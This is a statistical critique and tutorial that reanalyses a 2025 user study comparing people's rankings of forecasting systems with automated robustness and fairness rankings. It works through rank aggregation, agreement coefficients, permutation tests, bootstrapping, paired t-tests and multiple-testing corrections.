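The accuracy question in the 2025 study gives some reason to doubt the second point. The automated ranking correlated at 0.91 with participants' own rankings under drop-to-zero and only 0.14 under value-halved, yet participants gave it average accuracy marks of 2.92 and 2.81. One would expect people to give a much lower mark to a ranking that hardly resembled their own. Participants may have had little faith in their own rankings, or they may have chosen a middling answer because they could not judge. The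 averages don't show which explanation is right.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether the average answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, were above 2, and all of them were. The average accuracy ratings in all three panels were slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3 (the fairness panel's was 2.77). Based on the published standard deviations, each was within about one standard error of the midpoint (the standard error is the typical size of chance variation in an average), so the participants as a group neither clearly accepted nor clearly rejected the rankings.

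The direction of a scale can also cause errors. On the difficulty questions, 1 meant most difficult. A participant who skims the instructions could easily enter 5 for a very difficult task, and her answer would count as the opposite of what she meant. Labelling every point in words prevents this.

A decoy ranking is an easy way to test the accuracy question. The researcher shows a randomly chosen part of the group a shuffled ranking instead of the automated one, and tells them so afterwards. If the shuffled ranking gets the same ratings as the automated one, the question does not usefully measure perceived accuracy.

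### Combining many rankings into one

The simplest consensus ranking sorts the systems by mean rank. The Borda count gives the same result in a different form: with n systems, a first place earns n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and so on down to 0. The Kemeny order is the one that contradicts the participants' pairwise preferences as few times as possible. These methods can disagree even in a tiny study. Suppose five people rank three systems:

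| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | X | Y | Z |
| Two people | Y | Z | X |

X gets 3 × 2 = 6 Borda points, Y gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and Z gets 2, so the Borda order is Y, X, Z. But three of the five people prefer X to Y. The order X, Y, Z contradicts four individual preferences, two for Y over X and two for Z over X, while Y, X, Z contradicts five. No order contradicts fewer than four, so the Kemeny order is X, Y, Z.

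The difference comes from Z. The two people who prefer Y also put X below Z, so X loses an extra point from each of them. Without Z in the study, X would beat Y by three to two under either method. A Borda ranking can depend on which other systems the researcher included, which is a concern when she has picked six out of eleven. The Kemeny order always puts a system first if it beats every other system by a majority, but it ignores how far apart people placed two systems, and several orders can tie for best.

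The Bradley–Terry model suits pairwise choices, especially when each participant judges only some of the pairs. It gives every system a positive strength s and assumes that

P(i ranks above j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. When every pair is compared equally often, the resulting order is the same as the Borda order. For the five people above, the fitted probability that X ranks above Y is only 0.42, although three of the five ranked X higher. One strength per system cannot describe a group with two such different opinions.

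*Rating Quality of Diverse Time Series Data by Meta-learning from LLM Judgment* (2025) uses the model to score the quality of time series from pairwise judgements by language models. The researchers tested the scores by adding controlled amounts of noise to synthetic judgements, and concluded that the method was sufficiently robust. They also found that agreement between the language models and people was mostly above 87%. Random noise is a mild test, however, because it tends to cancel out over many comparisons, unlike a mistake that all judges share, such as always preferring the smoother graph.

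If everyone prefers the ideal system in every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit, so the researcher should leave the ideal system out of the model. One person's 15 choices are also not independent, so to calculate an interval for a strength, the researcher should resample whole participants, not single choices.

Mean rank is a reasonable default for full rankings, with the Kemeny order as a check. If the two differ, the researcher should report which systems change places. She should choose the main method before comparing either result with the automated ranking, since otherwise she could pick whichever consensus matches it best.

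### Kendall's W: do the participants agree with one another?

Any set of rankings has a consensus, even one that people filled in at random. Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures how much agreement lies behind it. It runs from 0, when all systems have the same total rank, to 1, when everybody gives the same order. For m people and n systems without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

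Each system's total is the sum of the ranks participants gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. When participants agree, some systems have low totals and others high ones, so S is large.

In the five-system example, one participant ranked the systems by error on disturbed input and another by error on clean input. A third could rank them by growth in error, as the automated method does.

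| System | Disturbed error | Clean error | Growth | Total | Difference from 9 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 16 |

The squares add up to 34, so W = (12 × 34)/(9 × 120) = 0.38. This sounds like moderate agreement, but W is hard to read when the group is small, because random rankings by m people give an average W of 1/m, or 0.33 for three. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of participants is easier to interpret, and it follows directly from W:

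average ρ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The three participants' W of 0.38 means an average ρ of 0.07, so they barely agree. With 26 people, the same W would mean an average ρ of about 0.36.

If participants may rank systems as tied, each tied system receives the average of the places its group shares. The denominator of W then becomes m²(n³ − n) − mΣ(t³ − t), where t is the number of systems in a tied group and the sum covers every tied group in every participant's ranking.

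Researchers should report W before any comparison with an automated ranking, because the consensus alone can hide disagreement between participants. Here, one participant agrees completely with the automated order, one agrees partly, and one ranks the systems in nearly the opposite order. Sorting the totals in the table gives the consensus order C, A, B, D, E, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the automated order. A reader who saw only that correlation might conclude that people partly agree with the method.

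Averaging over a large group can hide individual disagreement even more, because it removes noise. If the average correlation between two participants is only 0.1, the consensus rankings of two separate groups of 26 would have an expected correlation of roughly 0.74, by the standard formula for the reliability of an average. A consensus ranking can therefore correlate highly with an automated ranking even if most individuals agree only weakly with either.

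W also has a limitation, because it can be low both when people answer at random and when they form two camps with firm but opposite views. The five people who ranked X, Y and Z have a W of 0.28 and an average ρ of 0.1, although agreement within each camp is perfect. Listing the correlation for each pair of people reveals the split, since four of the ten pairs have a ρ of 1 and the other six have a ρ of −0.5.

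Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how much their participants agreed with one another, so it is hard to know how to act on the weak result for value-halved. If the 26 people agreed on an order that differed from the automated one, the score probably misses something that users see in the graphs, and its designers should find out what. If the participants disagreed, there was no common human ranking for the method to match, and the graphs or the instructions should be improved first.

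## Measuring how far two rankings agree

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared participants' rankings with the automated ones in three panels. Spearman's ρ was 0.73 for fairness, 0.91 for robustness under drop-to-zero and 0.14 for robustness under value-halved. They attribute the difference between the two robustness results to how people perceived the perturbations, because a price of zero is easy to spot but a halved price may be harder to identify.

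The participants' answers give this explanation little support, though it is plausible. On a scale where 1 was the most difficult, they rated the difficulty of ranking from graphs almost the same under drop-to-zero (2.69 on average) and value-halved (2.65). If halving had made the systems harder to tell apart, participants should have found that panel more difficult. If the robustness panels showed graphs of residuals, as the fairness panel did, participants had to notice differences in error, not the altered price.

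The systems may have been closer together under value-halved. In the later edition's scores, with company as the confounder and without the random and biased baselines, APE ranges from 5.47 to 39.23 under drop-to-zero and from 1.94 to 19.38 under value-halved. Systems with similar scores easily change places in either ranking, and the instability of the automated ranking makes such changes more likely.

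### Which correlations are possible

Like the 0.91 for drop-to-zero, the fairness result of 0.73 means the calculation must have involved ties, averaged ranks or answers pooled across people. Without ties, Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − Σd²/35 for six systems and ρ = 1 − Σd²/56 for seven, which would include the ideal one. Σd² is always even, because the rank differences add up to zero, so ρ can take only certain values, and neither formula can give 0.73.

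| Published ρ | Nearest possible values, six systems | Nearest possible values, seven systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.71 and 0.77 | 0.71 and 0.75 |
| 0.91 | 0.89 and 0.94 | 0.89 and 0.93 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The most obvious kind of tie, with the automated method putting two of the six systems in each of its three levels, also doesn't explain any of the three published values. Its correlation with one untied human ranking could then only be 0.96, 0.84, 0.72 and so on down in equal steps. An average of 26 separate correlations could produce all three published values.

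### Correlations with ties

With ties, Spearman's ρ is calculated as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. In the five-system example from the start, the ratings put C and B in level 1, E and A in level 2, and D in level 3, so C and B each get rank 1.5, E and A each get 3.5, and D gets 5. The participant who ranked the systems C, A, B, D, E has a ρ of 0.58 with these ratings, while the shortcut formula would wrongly give 0.60.

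Her correlation with the untied automated ranking was only 0.5. Grouping the systems raised it because she had reversed E and A, which have the same rating. Ties can also lower a correlation. If only the automated ranking has ties, even a participant who orders every untied pair the same way cannot reach a correlation of 1. With six systems in three levels of two, the highest possible ρ is 0.96.

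Kendall's tau (τ) compares the rankings one pair of systems at a time. A pair is concordant if the same system is ahead in both rankings and discordant if the order is reversed. Without ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The same participant agrees with the untied automated ranking on seven of the ten pairs, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Kendall's τ is often somewhat lower than ρ for the same data, so a τ from one study shouldn't be compared with a ρ from another.

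The version for ties is tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers tied in each ranking. The ratings tie two of the ten pairs, and the participant ties none. She agrees with the ratings on six of the remaining eight pairs and disagrees on two, so τ_b = (6 − 2)/√(8 × 10) = 0.45. I would generally use tau-b for coarse ratings, because a reader can check which pairs count for and against agreement. Tau-b also has an upper limit, 0.89 in this example.

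### Pairwise accuracy and the top of the list

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of forecasters for which people and the automated method prefer the same one. Someone choosing between two forecasters probably cares more about this than about a correlation. Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a τ of 0.4, and choosing at random would give an accuracy of 50%.

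Working with pairs lets the researcher set aside those on which people have no clear preference. For example, she could count only pairs on which at least 19 of 26 participants prefer the same system. If people had no preference, a 19–7 split would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. She then avoids penalising the automated method for reversing two systems that people can't tell apart. She should choose the cut-off in advance and report how many pairs remain.

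Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, took this approach to machine translation, where researchers have long used automatic scores in place of human judges. They distinguished two kinds of mistake. A score can show an improvement where people see no significant difference or even a decline, or it can miss an improvement that people do see. Requiring a larger difference in score makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the best scores either were trustworthy only for impractically large improvements or had to be used so permissively that they filtered out little.

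A similar analysis would be useful for robustness. In the earlier edition's drop-to-zero scores, with industry as the confounder, Chronos and Phi-3 with plots differ by less than 3, while Chronos and ARIMA differ by 47. If people agreed with the automated order only when the gap was large, users could trust the large gaps and ignore the small ones. A single correlation for the whole list doesn't show how large a gap must be for users to trust it.

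Users who want only the best system need a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, such as average overlap. The researcher calculates what share of systems the two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, and so on to a chosen depth, then averages the shares.

| Participant's order | Automated order | ρ | Overlap at depths 1, 2, 3 | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
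| C, A, B, D, E | C, B, E, A, D | 0.5 | 1, 1/2, 2/3 | 0.72 |
| E, C, A, B, D | C, B, E, A, D | 0.5 | 0, 1/2, 2/3 | 0.39 |

Both participants have the same ρ and τ, but only the first would choose the system that the automated method recommends. The second participant's overlap is no better than chance, because random rankings of five systems have an average overlap of 0.4 at this depth. Researchers should report that chance level, which changes with the number of systems and the depth.

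Spearman's ρ or tau-b is probably the best main measure for testing whether people and a scoring method rank systems' robustness similarly, because the whole order matters. Pairwise accuracy is easier to explain to users. Top-weighted measures suit a study in which participants select a system, but with six systems they depend heavily on one or two positions in the ranking, so a single person's result is very noisy.

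### The exact permutation test

Statistical software often approximates the p-value for ρ with formulas that work best with many systems. With only six systems, a researcher can calculate it exactly by keeping the human ranking fixed, listing all 720 possible orders of the automated ranking, and calculating ρ for each. The one-sided p-value is the share of those orders with a ρ at least as high as the observed one.

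For example, 21 of the 720 orders have a ρ of 0.829 or more, so an observed ρ of 0.829 has a one-sided p-value of 21/720, or 0.029. The next lower ρ, 0.771, has a p-value of 37/720, or 0.051, which is slightly above the usual 5% level. The table gives the lowest ρ that reaches each level, with its exact p-value in brackets.

| Significance level | Six systems | Seven systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, one-sided | 0.829 (0.029) | 0.714 (0.044) |
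| 5%, two-sided | 0.886 (0.033) | 0.786 (0.048) |
| 1%, one-sided | 0.943 (0.008) | 0.893 (0.006) |
| 1%, two-sided | 1.000 (0.003) | 0.929 (0.007) |

These critical values apply only to untied rankings, but the method also works with ties and with any measure of agreement, including tau-b, average overlap or the mean of 26 correlations. The researcher calculates the chosen measure for every reordering. Ties reduce the number of distinct reorderings. If the automated ranking places six systems in three tied pairs, only 90 reorderings are distinct, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/90, or 0.011.

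Lakkaraju and colleagues publish no p-values for their correlations. If each correlation compares one consensus ranking with the automated one, 0.91 is significant at the 5% level with either six or seven systems. The fairness result of 0.73 would be significant in a one-sided test with seven systems but not with six, so its significance would depend on whether they counted the ideal system. The stricter threshold for six systems is the right one, because the test assumes that all orders are equally likely if the rankings are unrelated, which is false when anyone can recognise one system as the best.

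### What counts as one observation

The p-value also depends on whether the researcher treats the systems, the people or the individual ranks as the observations. With 26 people and six systems, the same ρ of 0.14 can give three quite different p-values.

| What ρ = 0.14 describes | Assumption behind the test | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One consensus ranking of six systems | All 720 orders are equally likely | 0.40 |
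| The mean of 26 people's correlations | Each person ranks at random, independently of the others | About 0.06 |
| 156 pairs of ranks (26 × 6) | Every pair is a separate observation | About 0.04 |

The last calculation is wrong, but it is an easy mistake to make when all the answers are in one spreadsheet column and the automated ranks are in another. It treats 26 opinions about the same six systems as if they were about 156 different systems. Without ties, the pooled correlation is exactly the mean of the 26 individual correlations, so pooling adds no information about the size of the agreement and only makes the result look more certain.

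The calculation for 26 people also assumes that their rankings are independent, but participants who look at the same graphs tend to make the same choices. For example, if everyone ranked the systems by the tallest spike, and this order happened to resemble the automated one slightly, all 26 rankings would show slight agreement because of a single coincidence.

A permutation test of the automated ranking avoids this problem because it keeps all 26 human rankings as they are, including whatever they have in common. It tests whether the automated ranking matches the human rankings better than a random order of the same systems would. The test has little power here because only six systems were ranked.

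A researcher could instead calculate a ρ for each participant and use an ordinary t-test to see whether the mean is above zero. This is valid if the participants are a random sample of users and she wants to draw conclusions about how users judge these six systems. The result would not support claims about other systems, however many people take part.

### An obvious best or worst system

Including the ideal system inflates ρ, as in the earlier example, where it rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Including an obviously bad system has the same effect, and the two together can make a negligible correlation look good. Suppose the automated method ranks six systems from 1 to 6, and people rank the same systems 4, 1, 6, 3, 2 and 5. Σd² is then 30 and ρ is 0.14. The researcher now adds one system that comes first in both rankings and another that comes last in both.

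| Systems compared | ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairwise accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original six | 0.14 | 0.07 | 53% | 0.40 |
| With an obvious best | 0.46 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.15 |
| With an obvious worst as well | 0.64 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.048 |

Adding an ideal forecaster and then a terrible one doesn't change how much the two rankings disagree about the original six systems. Σd² stays at 30, but the denominator of Spearman's formula grows from 210 to 336 and then to 504, so the coefficient rises. Kendall's τ and pairwise accuracy also rise, because the rankings agree on every pair that contains an obvious system. The result becomes statistically significant, although the only new finding is that people can recognise the two obvious systems.

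The paper mentions an ideal system only in its description of the fairness panel and doesn't say whether the correlations include it. If all three do, and both rankings put it first with no ties, removing it would lower the fairness correlation from 0.73 to 0.57 and the drop-to-zero correlation from 0.91 to 0.86. The value-halved correlation would fall from 0.14 to about −0.4, so the "weak positive correlation" would be negative. These recalculated values are a reason to check the raw data, but they are too uncertain to replace the published ones.

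Mathur and colleagues found the same problem in data from WMT, an annual machine-translation conference that compares automatic scores with human ratings. One score, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings of 22 English–German systems, but this fell to −0.01 without two unusually poor systems. For English–Kazakh, removing two of the eleven systems lowered the correlation for BLEU, a widely used score, from 0.85 to 0.58.

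These are Pearson correlations of the scores themselves, which are more sensitive to extreme values than rank correlations. WMT originally used Spearman's ρ but switched to Pearson's correlation in 2014 because ρ heavily penalised automatic scores for reversing the order of systems that were nearly equal. Ranks limit the influence of an extreme system, since the worst can only be one place below the second worst, but the table shows that they don't remove it.

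Removing outliers can also raise the correlation. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, and its correlation rose from −0.77 to 0.13 when that system was removed. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because that would hide a serious error in the automatic score.

They also propose a rule for finding outliers without choosing them by eye. The rule uses only the human scores s, so that it doesn't discard systems just because people and the automatic score disagree about them:

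z = (s − median(s)) / MAD, where MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

A system is an outlier if z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose people give six systems average grades of 62, 60, 58, 57, 55 and 20 out of 100. The median is 57.5, the median distance from it is 2.5, and MAD is 3.7. The last system has a z of about −10, and the others are all between −1.3 and 1.3. The rule uses medians because an extreme grade would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation.

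This rule requires grades, so it can't be applied in a study that collects only rankings. The researcher can still leave out the ideal system and any baseline designed to fail, and report ρ with and without each remaining system that nearly everyone places first or last.

### How averaging people raises the correlation

A consensus ranking usually agrees with the automated ranking much better than individual people's rankings do, because averaging reduces noise. The size of the improvement depends on the number of people (m), their average correlation with the automated ranking (r), and their average correlation with one another (c).

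To derive it, subtract the average rank from each ranking and rescale it to have a variance of 1. All untied rankings of the same systems have the same variance, so this treats everyone equally. The rest takes three steps:

1. The covariance between the mean human ranking and the automated ranking is the average of the individual covariances, which is r.
2. The variance of the mean human ranking combines m individual variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances that average c. Dividing their sum by m² gives (1 + (m − 1)c)/m.
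3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The automated ranking has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation R between the mean human ranking and the automated ranking is

R = r √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c))

If 26 people have an average correlation of 0.40 with the automated ranking and 0.20 with one another, then R = 0.40 × √(26/6) = 0.83. The same people would give very different results in groups of other sizes:

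| Number of people averaged | Correlation of their mean ranks with the automated ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 26 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.89 |

The formula is exact for mean ranks when nobody's ranking has ties. If the researcher converts the mean ranks back to places from 1 to 6, ρ will differ a little from R.

The higher figure, 0.83, is suitable for testing whether the automated method captures what users have in common. The average individual correlation of 0.40 is the better guide to how closely a typical user would agree with the ranking, and readers should not infer this from 0.83. A good report gives both figures, together with c or Kendall's W.

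The published 0.91 could therefore be either the correlation of a consensus or an average of individual correlations, and the raw rankings would show which. If it is the correlation of a consensus, and participants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.20 with one another, the average individual correlation with the automated ranking was only about 0.44. If it is an average of individual correlations, then by the formula c must have been at least 0.82, because R cannot exceed 1, so the participants must have agreed closely with each other.

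An average individual correlation can be interpreted by imagining that some participants copy the automated ranking exactly and the others rank at random. A mean ρ of 0.14 is what one would expect if one participant in seven copied it. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a measure of whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same images. For two classifiers of equal accuracy, the measure equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it otherwise answered at random.

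Researchers still commonly pool people's rankings. In *PROVE*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested automatic scores for software that removes objects from images and videos. For each image or video, 20 participants ranked the outputs of four models, and the researchers combined these rankings with the Borda count. Their new score, RC-S, had an average Kendall's τ of 0.59 with the pooled rankings across six datasets, ranging from 0.31 to 0.76. Because the rankings were pooled, these correlations measure how well RC-S predicts the group's preference, and its agreement with a single viewer is probably lower.

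With four models and no ties, τ can only be 0, ±1/3, ±2/3 or ±1, so a figure like 0.76 is presumably an average over many videos. Using many videos is a strength because an odd result for one has little influence. However, every video compares the same four models, and the score could be wrong for a fifth model with a different kind of fault.

Li and colleagues also found that some older scores had strongly negative correlations with people's rankings. One score, which compares only the background outside the removed object, had a τ of −0.74 on 100 difficult videos. Noise in the rankings would tend to bring τ towards 0, so a value this low suggests a consistent conflict. Their explanation is that such scores reward a model for leaving the background untouched even if it removes the object badly. A clearly negative correlation in a robustness study would likewise be a reason to check whether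 the score rewards something people dislike.

### The ceiling set by unreliable rankings

Even a perfect automated method cannot have a correlation of 1 with human rankings that contain random error. The attenuation formula that described the effect of an unstable score applies to people as well. If all differences between participants are random, the reliability of their mean ranking is

reliability = mc / (1 + (m − 1)c)

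For 26 people with c = 0.20, this is 5.2/6, or 0.87. The highest expected correlation with an error-free automated ranking is the square root of this, 0.93. For one person it is √0.20, or 0.45, so an individual correlation of 0.40 is close to the highest expected.

Errors in the automated ranking lower the ceiling further. The two editions' company scores under value-halved have a correlation of 0.22. If that were the automated ranking's reliability, the ceiling for this group would be 0.93 × √0.22, or about 0.44. The published correlation of 0.14 would still be low, but much closer to this ceiling than to 1.

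I would report the observed correlation and the ceiling side by side, rather than divide the first by the second and call the result the "true" agreement. In the example with 26 people, the division gives 0.83/0.93 = 0.89, the value in the table for an unlimited number of people. But with six systems the estimates of reliability are very uncertain, and the corrected figure can exceed 1.

The ceiling is also valid only if people's rankings differ solely because of random error. If people fall into two groups with different ideas of robustness, the researcher should compare the automated ranking with each group's ranking separately.

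Researchers can check how well individual participants agree with the group. They correlate each person's ranking with the mean ranking of the other 25, then average the results. With c = 0.20, the average would be about 0.42. The automated ranking in the example would have a correlation of 0.83 with the same groups of 25, so it would represent the group better than a typical participant does. This comparison is easier to understand than a reliability coefficient, and it keeps readers from judging the method by a standard that no participant could meet.

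### Bootstrapping over people and over systems

Bootstrapping can give a confidence interval for any of these measures. The researcher draws a random sample from her data, of the same size and with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. She then redoes the full calculation on this sample. After repeating both steps thousands of times, she takes the middle 95% of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

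Klein and colleagues used this method to re-examine comparisons between people and 52 image classifiers. They resampled the images and repeated every step of the calculation, including averaging over observers and types of image distortion. Many of the published differences between classifiers were not statistically significant. In their simulations with 400 images, the interval for the measure of shared mistakes was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in an influential earlier study.

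To estimate how much ρ depends on who took part, the researcher draws 26 participants with replacement, keeps each person's ranking whole, builds a new consensus and recalculates ρ. Repeating this many times gives an interval that applies to new participants judging the same six systems. Resampling single ranks would repeat the mistake of treating the data as 156 separate observations.

To generalise to other systems, she would have to resample the systems too, which works badly with six. A resample contains four different systems on average, and 1.5% of resamples contain all six. Copies of the same system also tie with each other in both rankings. The resulting interval will usually be very wide, and she should treat it as a rough warning.

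Mathur and colleagues show that a correlation based on four systems can be unstable. They sorted German–English translation systems by human rating and calculated correlations for groups of four neighbouring systems. BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems in places 2 to 5, but moving the group up one place, to the top four, changed the correlation to −1.

With so few systems, leaving out one at a time is simpler and easier to explain. In the example where people gave the systems places 4, 1, 6, 3, 2 and 5, ρ is 0.14 with all six included. Removing either the second or the last system in the automated ranking lowers it to −0.2, and removing any one of the other four raises it to 0.3. The data therefore don't establish whether the agreement is positive.

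Resampling cannot reveal or correct a biased choice of systems. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose six "representative" systems from eleven to keep the material simple for participants. If a researcher picks systems that differ clearly from one another, agreement will probably be higher than among the close competitors that a user has to choose between.

### Agreement and perceived accuracy

The correlations can also be compared with participants' direct judgements of the automated rankings. The published table of answers lists only question numbers, but the order of questions in each panel indicates that questions 5, 9 and 13 asked participants to rate the automated ranking's accuracy from 1 to 5.

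| Panel | ρ with participants' rankings | Mean accuracy rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.73 | 2.77 | 1.18 |
| Robustness, drop-to-zero | 0.91 | 2.92 | 1.26 |
| Robustness, value-halved | 0.14 | 2.81 | 1.36 |

Averaging participants' rankings may partly explain why the accuracy ratings barely differ while the correlations differ so much. If the published correlations compare the automated ranking with a consensus ranking, the automated ranking may have differed considerably from most people's own rankings in every panel. With an average correlation of 0.20 between participants, the consensus values of 0.91 and 0.14 would correspond to average individual correlations of 0.44 and 0.07. This smaller gap is easier to reconcile with similar accuracy ratings, because no participant saw the consensus.

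Similar averages don't prove that people judged the rankings equally accurate. The average ratings for the two robustness panels differ by 0.12 points. If each person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −0.4 to 0.6. The study could therefore have missed a drop of half a point under value-halved.

The individual answers allow a better test than these averages. A researcher can calculate ρ between each participant's ranking and the automated one, then check whether people with a higher ρ also gave the automated ranking a higher accuracy rating. If they did, the ratings reflect agreement to some extent, and the similar averages are partly due to noise. If participants whose rankings were nearly opposite to the automated one rated it as highly as those who matched it, the accuracy question measured something else, such as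 general trust in the method.

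## Testing whether a ranking is easier to use than graphs

Each panel of the 2025 study produced two difficulty ratings, one for the graphs and one for the automated ranking. Because 1 meant most difficult, a higher average means an easier task.

| Panel | Ease with graphs | Ease with the ranking | Published t | Published one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, drop-to-zero | 2.69 | 3.23 | −1.89 | 0.03 |
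| Robustness, value-halved | 2.65 | 3.08 | −1.62 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | 2.54 | 2.92 | −1.18 | 0.12 |

The ranking had the higher average in all three panels. Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that it significantly reduced the difficulty of comparing systems for robustness, but not for fairness. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, and part of the difference in averages probably comes from how the study asked its questions.

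### The paired t-test, step by step

Some people call everything difficult and others call everything easy. A paired t-test removes these habits by comparing each person's two answers with each other. For drop-to-zero it works like this:

1. Subtract each person's rating of the graphs from the same person's rating of the ranking. Someone who gave the graphs 2 and the ranking 4 has a difference of 2.
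2. Average the 26 differences. This gives 3.23 − 2.69 = 0.54.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the differences and divide it by √26. The result is the standard error.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error to get t.
5. Look up the p-value for this t. The null hypothesis is that the average difference among all users is zero.

Lakkaraju and colleagues don't publish the standard error, but a reader can calculate it by reversing step 4: 0.54/1.89 = 0.28. The published t is negative only because they subtracted in the other order. For 26 people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.06 standard errors to each side of the average. The values in the next table are calculated this way from the published averages and t-values.

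| Panel | Average difference | Standard error | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, drop-to-zero | 0.54 | 0.28 | −0.05 to 1.13 | 0.07 |
| Robustness, value-halved | 0.42 | 0.26 | −0.12 to 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.29 to 1.06 | 0.25 |

Every interval includes both zero and a gain of more than 0.9 points, which would be a large improvement on a five-point scale. The results are therefore compatible with the ranking being no easier to use than graphs or much easier, but they make it unlikely that the ranking is much harder to use.

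Having the same people rate both displays made the comparison more precise. If different people had rated them, with 26 in each group, the standard error for drop-to-zero would have been 0.36 and t only 1.5. The gain is modest because each person's two answers were only loosely related. The published figures imply correlations of about 0.37 for drop-to-zero, 0.52 for value-halved and 0.25 for fairness.

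The paper reports its results as t(26), where the number in brackets should be the degrees of freedom. A paired test has one fewer degree of freedom than it has pairs, so with 26 participants the paper should have reported t(25). The error hardly changes the p-values, but a reader could wrongly infer that 27 people took part.

### Conclusions that depend on the threshold

Lakkaraju and colleagues count a one-sided p-value below 0.10 as significant. This is lenient, because a result passes whenever its 80% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. At the more common 5% level, the drop-to-zero result would be significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one, and the value-halved result would not be significant in either.

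A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers hypothesized that rankings reduce difficulty. A two-sided interval also covers the possibility that a ranking could make comparison harder, for example by hiding how close two systems are, which a designer would want to know.

The paper is also inconsistent on fairness. The text reports no significant change, but in the table of hypotheses the same p-value of 0.12 is the basis for concluding that users found rankings easier "with a confidence interval of 85 %". The table gives a confidence level of 95% for the p-value of 0.03, 90% for 0.06 and 85% for 0.12, so the level seems to depend on the result. If researchers choose the level after seeing the p-value, almost any result in the expected direction can count as significant.

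The results also don't show that the ranking helped more with robustness than with fairness. The gain for drop-to-zero was only 0.15 points larger than the gain for fairness, a difference of about half a standard error or less unless people's gains in the two panels were very strongly correlated. The two gains are statistically indistinguishable, even though only one of the p-values fell below the threshold. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the graphs may explain the weaker result for fairness. But one would expect complex graphs to increase the gain, because a ranking should help most when the graphs are hard to read.

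The paper tests whether each average rating is above 2, but these tests add little because the middle of the scale is 3. Twenty-six people answering at random would average about 3, which would give a t of about 3.6 against 2 and a p-value below 0.001. Under drop-to-zero, the ranking's average of 3.23 has a published t of 4.33 against 2, but its t against the midpoint of 3 is 0.8. So participants did not clearly find the ranking easy to use, and at most found it less difficult than the graphs.

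### Three tests and Holm's correction

If the ranking made no difference and the three tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.10 would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single test.

Holm's correction keeps this probability below the chosen threshold, even when the tests are related, as they are when the same people answer in every panel. The researcher sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, she raises it to match.

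| Panel | One-sided p-value | After Holm | Two-sided p-value | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, drop-to-zero | 0.035 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Robustness, value-halved | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Fairness | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After the correction, no panel passes even the 10% threshold, though the result for drop-to-zero depends on rounding. Its t of 1.89 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.035, which the paper prints as 0.03. Multiplying the recalculated value by three gives 0.11, which fails, but using the printed value would give 0.09, which passes.

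Lakkaraju and colleagues could object that they stated separate hypotheses for robustness and fairness, so only the two robustness panels should be corrected together. Holm's correction would then give both panels a one-sided p-value of 0.07, which is significant at the 10% level. Either grouping is reasonable, so the researcher should choose one before she collects any answers.

She could avoid most of this by averaging each participant's three gains and running a single t-test on the 26 averages. The overall gain was 0.45 points. Its two-sided p-value would be about 0.01 if people's gains in the three panels were unrelated, and about 0.13 if they were perfectly correlated. The actual p-value is probably between the two, but calculating it requires the individual answers.

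### The same averages from very different answers

The t-test treats the difference between ratings of 1 and 2 as equal to the difference between 4 and 5. Two common alternatives rely less on the numbers:

- **Sign test:** ignore people who gave both displays the same rating, and apply the earlier coin-toss calculation to the numbers who found the ranking easier and harder.
- **Wilcoxon signed-rank test:** rank the changes by size, ignoring their direction, then compare the sum of the ranks for people who found the ranking easier with the sum for those who found it harder.

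The choice could matter a great deal for this study. Each invented group below has 26 people, whose answers can be arranged to match the published averages and standard deviations for drop-to-zero, with a t of 1.895.

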